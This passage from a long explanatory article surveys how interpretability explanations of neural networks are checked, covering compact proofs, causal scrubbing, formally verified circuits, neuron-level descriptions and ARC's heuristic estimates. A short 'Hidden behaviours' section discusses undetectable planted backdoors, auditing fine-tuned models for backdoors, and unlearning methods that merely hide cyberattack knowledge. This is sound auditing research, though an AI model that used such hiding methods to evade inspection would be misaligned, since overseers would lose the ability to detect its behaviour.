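Gross and colleagues produced 100 sub-cubic strategies by varying where they applied such steps, which brought the total number of strategies to 102. The table gives averages over the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (per cent) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
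|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 34.9 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified QK table | 67.5 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Simplified QK table and direct path | 61.0 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| QK table never multiplied out | 31.6 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| QK table and direct path never multiplied out | 28.3 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column measures how much the proof has to look up without an explanation. Brute force looks up 2³⁰ numbers, the scores of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ inputs. The computation needed for the variants in the last four rows grows more slowly as the model gets bigger, but at this size they save almost nothing over the ordinary sub-cubic proof.

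These guarantees concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows errors on about 790,000 inputs, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. Ten thousand random tests would typically support a figure of about 98.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The proved figure is certain, but far too loose to rule out rare failures. Gross told Filan that the method can easily give dangerous inputs more weight, since it already bounds the worst result in each group, but that the bounds might then be much worse.

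### Does a more faithful explanation give a better proof?

The simplified proofs treat the QK table as rank one, meaning that each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The row's number is nearly constant, and the column's number increases with the size of the token. The table is close to rank one because its largest singular value, which measures the strength of its main pattern, averages about 7,800, while the second largest averages about 13.

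The same explanation is more faithful to models in which the main pattern is more dominant. Gross and colleagues found that these models also tend to get better guarantees from the same type of proof. For the strategy with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in the ratio of the two singular values goes with a guarantee about two percentage points higher. The ratio accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee between models (R² = 0.41). With longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, it accounted for 22 to 42 per cent.

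This is only moderate evidence that faithfulness matters, because most of the variation has other causes. The pattern is the opposite across different strategies, where the proofs that use the most understanding have the worst guarantees. Those proofs also compress the model the most, and inexact compression loses some accuracy.

### Structureless noise

The QK table is the product of four matrices: the embeddings of the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings of the other numbers. To make the computation a proof needs proportional to the number of weights, we would have to avoid multiplying these matrices together. We could instead approximate each matrix separately by its main pattern and bound the effect of what is left over.

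The remainder is small and looks random, and Gross and colleagues call it structureless noise. Most of it cancels out in the actual product, but a proof cannot assume this without justification. These models use vectors of 32 numbers. Suppose every entry in the four leftover matrices has size ε and a random sign. Each entry in their product is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size ε⁴. This sum is typically about 181ε⁴, but if the proof has to allow for all the signs agreeing, it could be 32,768ε⁴, which is 181 times as large.

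The real matrices behave similarly. When Gross and colleagues combined the separate errors pessimistically, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guaranteed accuracy trivial. They suspect that such errors often cancel for no reason that can be explained briefly.

For a single attention head, we can multiply the matrices together. Even with GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes about 2 trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. But Gross told Filan that this doesn't work when there are nonlinear steps between the matrices. The proof then has to account for how the noise affects each of those steps, which can take as much work as running every input.

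He compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. The explanation would have to describe the processes that cause growth and also show that no molecule in the body acts as a poison. Interpretability research concentrates on the structure that produces a behaviour, but a proof also has to establish that nothing else in the network interferes with that behaviour.

### Combining permutations

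In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer. Their main task involves the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network takes two rearrangements, x and y, and must predict the one that has the same effect as both combined, written x·y. There are 14,400 possible inputs.

They found that many of the trained networks approximate a function with a useful symmetry. Its score for an answer z depends only on x⁻¹·z·y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is the right answer. So if the function is right on one input, it is right on all of them. The proof uses this as follows:

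1. Build an idealised network that has the symmetry exactly.
2. Run it once to find its margin, the amount by which the right answer beats the best wrong one. The symmetry makes this margin the same for every input.
3. For each input, bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

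They trained 100 networks. The compact proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100. Gross said that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into the error terms in step 3, and very little into the calculation about the idealised network.

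Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from their own explanation in one of two specific ways. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. An earlier explanation by other researchers, which groups the rearrangements into sets called cosets, gave a guarantee of 0 per cent for every network. It described real patterns in individual neurons but not how the neurons combine to produce an answer, so the proof had to assume the worst case for that step.

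### Adding numbers on a circle

Both case studies avoid a serious difficulty, because the max-of-four models have no MLP and the permutation networks have a symmetry that removes most of the work. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to explain an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, where 40 + 30 is 11 because the count returns to 0 after 58.

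Earlier work had shown that such models place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, but had treated the MLP as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ goes once round the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron acts as one thin rectangle under the curve, and adding up the neurons gives approximately the area.

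This turns a question about 512 neurons into a standard one about how accurately rectangles approximate an area. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(y) into y/2, which is linear and easy to summarise, and |y|/2, which is harder. The slope of the curve for the harder part never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's error can be bounded using its width and position, whatever a, b and c are. Adding up these bounds takes time proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require checking all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

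For the four frequencies the main model uses, the bounds on the relative error were between 48 and 70 per cent, while the actual errors were between 3 and 5 per cent. The bounds are loose because errors from rectangles that are too high cancel errors from rectangles that are too low, and Yip and colleagues do not know how to account for this without a lot of computation. A bound below 100 per cent still shows that the neurons approximate the integral to some extent, but it does not guarantee the model's accuracy.

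Another 150 models were trained to see whether the explanation was specific to one network. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as the explanation requires. Where the approximation was good in those models, the median bound was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a bound that did not use the explanation.

### Attempts on language models

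People wrote all of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 paper that Gross worked on, describes a way to build a proof automatically for any model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the values in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few "features" from a large list. The proof treats this description as the explanation and bounds the error layer by layer:

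error after layer l ≤ K × error after layer l − 1 + new error in layer l,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. When K is above 1, errors can multiply from layer to layer, as they do with interval bounds.

Some of the new error comes from interactions between features. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but handling the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. Checking every combination of features would take too long, so the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the rest as error.

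In a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total feature input to a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 60 per cent, and it still reproduced the model's values almost as well. But its descriptions were much worse in deep layers, preserving only 13 per cent of the last layer's contribution to performance, compared with over 90 per cent of the first layer's.

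The resulting bounds are meaningful within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The researchers expected this and mainly use the error terms to study how features interact. Nobody seems to have taken compact proofs of overall performance much beyond toy tasks. In September 2026, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* still described proofs about models that find the largest number as the closest earlier attempt to formalise an interpretation.

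### What Gross expects

Gross told Filan that the project began as a way to get proofs and gradually became a way to grade explanations. A short proof with a tight guarantee is hard to fake, so it gives people or AI systems that try to interpret networks a target. By that standard, he said, current interpretability looks "horrible", although he thinks it does reasonably well at discovering new structure.

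He does not expect compact proofs about deployed models as they are now. He thinks the best available proof for those would be little more than running the model on every input, merging a few that are nearly identical, such as texts that differ only in how a word is capitalised. He sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to change the model, for example by training it to suppress the noise. Some noise would be harder to remove because it comes from parts that do useful work elsewhere. When people need guarantees, he would usually rather have a model write simpler software and prove things about that software.

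### A prerequisite, or a help in toy cases?

In the same interview, Gross called the search for reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can find them without understanding the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of interpretability methods, similarly holds that meaningful bounds generally require an explanation of the mechanism. The experiments support a more modest claim, that in small networks, knowing the mechanism led to proofs that beat the baseline by a wide margin, and proofs often failed when that knowledge was incomplete.

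A short proof may exist even if an attempt to find one fails. Wu and colleagues accept that their test of the coset explanation may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Nobody has shown that every short proof depends on understanding the weights, so the claim that understanding is a prerequisite has not been established. The claim is false for some properties, as LipNeXt's proofs of local robustness show. It is more plausible for global properties of ordinary trained networks, where purely mechanical methods have achieved very little.

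The max-of-four results also weaken the claim, because most of the reduction in computation in this example required very little interpretability. The cubic proof reduced the computation by a factor of about four million, and it relies mainly on the architecture, plus the knowledge that the model gets its answer by attending to one number. Using the detailed account of the QK table reduced the computation by a further factor of 16, but lowered the guarantee from 95 to 70 per cent. This further reduction would be much larger with a realistic vocabulary.

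Whether understanding the weights shortens a proof depends largely on what counts as understanding. If any structure that shortens a proof counts, the claim is true almost by definition. The measure of unexplained dimensions has this problem, because it counts the values a proof has to check one by one, and that count is bound to rise with the proof's length. The claim is more substantive if it means understanding by people. But a computer might find a short proof that no person can follow, and Gross treats explaining such a proof to people as a separate problem.

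Understanding the weights may also not be enough. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, so for language models it is hard to tell whether proofs fail because of poor explanations or because of noise that no explanation would remove. Gross and colleagues had a good explanation of the max-of-four models. They knew what the QK table does and had measured how little their explanation left out, but the proofs that avoided multiplying out the table guaranteed less than a third of the answers. This is one reason ARC, which funded the work, now looks for arguments less strict than proof.

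## How can an account of the weights be checked?

If a compact proof gives a weak guarantee, the explanation behind it may be wrong, but structureless noise can weaken the guarantee even when the explanation is good. Researchers therefore also test explanations directly, usually by ablation or a related method.

### Ablation

Suppose someone claims that the first neuron of the small network g doesn't matter. We can test this by running g with another number in place of the neuron's contribution. There are three common choices:

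- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the neuron's average contribution over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses its contribution on a different input, chosen at random.

How important the neuron looks depends on the ablation method. When both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the neuron adds an average of 0.636 to the output. Zero ablation changes the output by an average of 0.64, mean ablation by 0.22 and resample ablation by about 0.3.

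*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for resampling a neuron's value rather than setting it to zero. A later layer may rely on the neuron always being near 5, even if its exact value carries no useful information. Setting the neuron to zero would then break the network for a reason unrelated to the claim being tested. Resampling keeps the values the neuron normally takes and removes only their connection to the current input.

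All three methods try only some of the possible replacements. Resampling can change g's output by as much as 1.272, if it pairs (10, 10) with (0, 0). But only about one random pair in 65,000 changes the output by more than 1.2, while a pessimal ablation has to allow for the worst case.

An ablation can also hide a fault. At (10, 0), g returns 10.853, but with the first neuron set to zero it returns 10.061, which is closer to the right answer. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that g works well there without the neuron, and would miss that the neuron causes most of the error.

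### Causal scrubbing

Most explanations contain several claims about how the parts of a network work together, and causal scrubbing tests all of these claims at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple calculations and matches each calculation to a part of the network.

In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines the two checks into "at least one is". Part C plays no role. If this is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless:

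1. On the input (5, 6, 7), we can give A the value it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
2. We can give C the value it has on any input at all.

The algorithm starts at the output and works back to the inputs, making as many of these replacements as the explanation allows. It draws the replacement values at random from a dataset and measures how well the network still performs. A large drop in performance means the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

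Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Their explanation was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They used a scale on which the intact model scores 100 per cent and shuffled labels score 0. The explanation scored 88 per cent when it specified how the first two heads work, 84 per cent when it specified how the third works, and 72 per cent when it specified both. A more specific explanation allows more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

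The second test was on induction, where a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this scored 35 per cent, and a more complicated one scored 86 per cent.

The full parentheses explanation mixes values from up to 51 inputs in a single run. A dataset of 1,000 strings allows up to 10¹⁵³ combinations, so the test covers a tiny fraction of them. The test also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset, and it can overrate an explanation that leaves something out. For example, if one part of a model applies a rule of thumb and another part suppresses it, ignoring the second part makes the rule look more effective on inputs where the rule is right.

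Geiger (2025) describes ablation-style tests, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis within one mathematical theory, which makes it clearer what claim each method tests. But a precise claim still needs a check that covers every case.

### Joining a circuit to its network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to test circuits, which are sets of components such as neurons or the filters of an image network. They place a copy of the network beside the original, fix the values of all the copy's components outside the circuit, and give both networks the same input. The pair forms one larger network, so an ordinary verifier can search for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ.

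A circuit C is input-robust if no such input exists:

for every z in Z, ‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where Z is a region around some example inputs and f_C is the copy with the fixed values.

Take the circuit in g that consists of the second and third neurons, and fix the first neuron's contribution at its mean. The two outputs then differ by

|0.0792x₁ + 0.048x₂ − 0.636|,

which is never more than 0.636 on the square. The circuit is therefore input-robust for δ = 0.7. If we fix the contribution at zero instead, the difference reaches 1.272 and the same circuit fails.

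Patching-robustness keeps the input fixed at a reference example x and varies the excluded components instead. It requires that

for every z in Z, ‖f_C(x, with the other components as they are on z) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Here the copy runs on x while the original runs on z and supplies the values for the excluded components. This amounts to resample ablation with every possible z instead of a random selection. For δ = 0.7, the circuit in g passes at (5, 5), where the first neuron is in the middle of its range, but fails at (10, 10), because z = (0, 0) lowers the output by 1.272.

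### Circuits that pass sampled tests and fail verification

Hadad and colleagues find a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time, leaving it out if the remaining circuit is still faithful. They compared a version that judges faithfulness on sampled inputs with one that uses α,β-CROWN to check the whole region. The table gives averages over 100 circuits for each set of images, with the excluded components fixed at zero.

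| Images | Sampled circuits faithful on the whole region (per cent) | Components (sampled / verified) | Seconds per circuit (sampled / verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST digits | 19.2 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 27.6 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| TaxiNet runway images | 9.5 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

The verified circuits were all faithful across the whole region because the algorithm only removes a component when the verifier can prove the removal is safe. They were only slightly larger than the circuits found by the sampled search, which had typically removed a few components too many. But verification took about 13,000 times as long as the sampled search on CIFAR-10.

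The results for patching-robustness were similar. Between 38 and 58 per cent of the circuits found with zero ablation were patching-robust, compared with 33 to 63 per cent of those found with mean ablation. Mean ablation did better than zero ablation on two sets of images and worse on the other two. The verified circuits were all patching-robust, but took up to an hour and a half each.

This is good evidence that we can infer little about nearby inputs when a circuit passes random tests. But the comparison makes testing look worse than it is, because random sampling is a weak test. An attack that searches for the worst input would probably have found some of the bad circuits in far less time than a proof takes.

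These are also small vision models, and the regions are small neighbourhoods of particular images. The method needs a verifier that can handle a network joined to a copy of itself, so it can't yet be used on large language models. Checking an explanation this way requires verification to be feasible already, which weakens the hope that explanations will make it feasible. A verified circuit also only lists the components that matter, and someone still has to work out what they compute.

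### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Small circuits are usually easier to understand, so researchers look for minimal ones. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds, and illustrate them with a network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. It uses the operation XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Anything combined with itself therefore gives 0. The six components are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

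The output combines all six with XOR. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is always x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
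| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The first example differs from the one in the paper, v₁ to v₅, which is also locally minimal. The second is not subset-minimal because we can remove v₂ and v₃ together.

The circuit of v₂ and v₄ computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. It is faithful and minimal, in that nothing can be cut from it, yet it shares no component with the circuit that contains only v₁. The two circuits describe different ways of getting the answer. Proving that a circuit is faithful and minimal therefore doesn't show that it is the only correct account of the network.

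The stronger kinds of minimal circuit usually take more verifier queries to find. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the network's size for a quasi-minimal circuit, and can grow with the square of the size for a locally minimal one. A single pass through the components gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. The XOR network doesn't meet this condition, because v₁ is faithful on its own but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

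Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition does hold if a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and any values the components can take separately can also occur together. The last requirement is hard to meet. For example, if one neuron computes x and another computes −x, they can take the values (1, −1) or (−1, 1), but never (1, 1).

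The smallest faithful circuit can be found using blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Under the same condition, the smallest collection that includes at least one component from every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Checking blocking sets of up to three components gave a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the single-pass search had already found a circuit of this size, so its circuit was as small as possible.

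### The difficulty of finding circuits

A network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ possible circuits. Clever searches avoid trying them all, but *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even after many practical obstacles are removed. It also proves that accepting an approximate answer does not avoid the difficulty.

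Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to answer different questions about circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They introduce quasi-minimal circuits, an example of a modest goal that can be reached with few queries. Each query can still be hard to answer, because checking a circuit over a continuous region is a verification problem.

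Finding the smallest faithful circuit is hard in the worst case, so no one should expect a method that does it quickly for every network. Trained networks may still be easier to explain than the worst case, just as many 3-SAT instances are easy to solve.

### Features, pieces of weights or neurons

An account of a large model also needs suitable units. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so spreads each concept over several neurons.

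Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which, like crosscoders, describe a model's internal values with features, but usually for one layer at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts problems with this approach that had emerged by 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection.

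Another approach, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into simpler pieces that are meant to add up to the original weights. Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire expects the method to suit attention, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He thinks other parts of a model will need other tools, and that the MLP layers are already fairly tractable.

Neurons are the units that the model uses in an MLP layer. The layer's output is exactly the sum of their contributions, plus a constant in some models, so a proof has no reconstruction error to bound. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons to prefer features for tracing circuits.

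In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and argued that the best-known evidence for superposition was a mistake. He had helped to produce a famous example, a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

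Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak responses one includes and what counts as one thing.

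In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. A better comparison is with the figure in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model. Much of the improvement seems to come from better tools, although the standard for success may also have changed.

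Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses AI agents to explain neurons, also assigns several meanings to single neurons. In one of its examples, a neuron responds both to descriptions of causes and to certain uses of prepositions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids part of this dispute by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name John both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron did not mention John.

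They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. I find this more convincing than the 90 per cent figure because it depends less on finding one label for everything that activates a neuron.

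### Hidden behaviours

Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone can hide a behaviour in some networks so well that no efficient inspection of the weights will find it. Behaviours that come from ordinary training may be much easier to find. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of models before and after further training that gave them backdoors and other unwanted habits. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The paper also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

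These are useful results for auditors, but the comparison requires the earlier version of the model.

### How much do current accounts explain?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports the most detailed measurements, made on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

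AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Using only a description, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted the values that the second model predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

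These results concern one neuron at a time. They do not mean that the descriptions explain 73 per cent of the model's behaviour, because errors in thousands of descriptions could add up or interact. The weak activations have a small effect on average, but a proof would have to bound the most harm they could do together, as with structureless noise.

The texts used for testing matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the experiments on gibberish, attempts to bypass safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation is most useful on inputs like these, where people cannot easily guess what the model will do. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda has a related worry that even if we know most of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that it has no other role in combination with other neurons.

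Another way to check an explanation is to test whether it helps people or AI agents predict a model's behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt. Agents with tools that read the model's internal values did not do measurably better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools could still be accurate, since the transcript may already contain the useful information.

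Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing, later wrote that explanations look bad under the method because they are unimpressive. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and Redwood gave up interpretability research within months of the work. The neuron results are a reason for more optimism about finding useful structure in large models, but nobody has yet combined the descriptions into a faithful account of a whole language model.

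Such an account would also have to be exact to be used in a proof. "Adds the name John" is fairly easy to write as a formula over the model's outputs, but "responds to text about the Titanic" is as hard to define as "contains a pedestrian", so a verifier cannot check it across all possible texts.

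## Can something weaker than proof do the job?

ARC, the research group that funded the compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run. Its researchers instead try to estimate how a network behaves without proving it.

### Assuming there is no further structure

A proof has to assume the worst about every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC gives the example of an image model in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. The weights between the two largely explain why the later neuron works. But a proof that it works would also have to show that no other neuron responds to the same curves and cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume there is no such neuron unless they find one.

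Proving that a pattern is absent can be extremely hard. The digits of π look random, with each digit appearing about a tenth of the time, but ARC cites this as a case where mathematicians regarded a proof as out of reach. ARC says the same of some cryptographic hash functions, which scramble any input into a string that looks random, and of a gas spreading through a room. Each case has a simple informal argument for the expected result. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we should expect one in ten of them to be 0.

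A heuristic explanation is an argument of this kind. It assumes there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out and gives a best guess on that basis, which can be revised if someone points out more. For structureless noise, it would use the typical size of the total error, whereas a proof has to allow for the possibility that all the individual errors have the same sign.

ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the largest-of-four model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved minimums are, but unlike a proved minimum, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

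### Surprise accounting

To judge heuristic explanations, ARC proposed a measure called surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin. The first term counts the things in the explanation that happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would be by chance if the explanation were all we knew.

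ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. The same inputs go into a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. We can explain this in stages:

1. With no explanation, each output might as well be a coin toss. All 256 come up TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.
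2. The final gate is an OR gate. Noticing this costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each output now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one of each matching pair of connections has a NOT gate. Everywhere else, both have one or neither does. Describing this takes 15 bits, one for each pair. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.
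4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes another 7 bits. Since "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of them is therefore always TRUE, and so is the final output.

| What the explanation covers | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
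|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total on its own, but it is essential to the full explanation. Only the full explanation is a proof. Someone who had noticed only the OR gate would reasonably estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE for 75 per cent of inputs, but the correct figure is 100 per cent.

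Surprise accounting doesn't require an explanation to be elegant. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation as long as no other has lower total surprise.

Jacob Hilton (2025), ARC's vice-president of research, has since said in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that a drawback of this approach was the difficulty of saying why an explanation had to meet this particular standard. ARC now uses the more practical test of whether an explanation helps to estimate what a network will do.

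### The matching sampling principle

ARC uses an example to show how knowing a network's structure can help estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

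ARC conjectures that something similar is possible in general. Let M be a network with weights θ that takes a context c and a random input x and returns a number. The matching sampling principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for all weights θ there is an explanation no longer than roughly θ itself, such that for every ε:

- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
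- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the error that sampling would have with 1/ε² runs.
- G is "mechanistic".

The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the explanation could just contain the answer, but a short explanation cannot list the answers for every possible context.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but uses the word to mean that an estimate follows from the network's structure and not from a pattern in sampled outputs. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but a hundred test runs all return 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for the hundred inputs it had run, giving an average of 100/2ⁿ for n-bit inputs. It could return 1 only if the explanation included a reason why the other inputs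 behave the same way.

A hypothetical circuit with 100 input bits shows why one might expect such an estimator to keep up with sampling. The circuit outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, although a simple analysis predicts 50 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap this large must have a cause. Several gates may share the same inputs, in which case the explanation can describe the resulting correlations. Alternatively, only the first ten bits may matter, and the circuit may output 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it can assume even odds for the rest and still do a little better than sampling.

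ARC aims only to match sampling in general because of lucky or unlucky cases like this. It expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

These explanations are meant for an algorithm rather than for people, so they could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC doesn't need features with human labels, but it needs a complete account of the structure that affects the estimate, which is more than most interpretability research attempts.

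### Cumulant propagation

The best evidence for the principle comes from a case that needs no explanation because the weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output from summary statistics called cumulants, without running the network on any inputs. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the neurons' values, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values are from being normally distributed.

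The networks have n inputs, n neurons in each hidden layer and n outputs. The inputs are independent and normally distributed. A version of the method that tracks cumulants up to order K = 2 works like this:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
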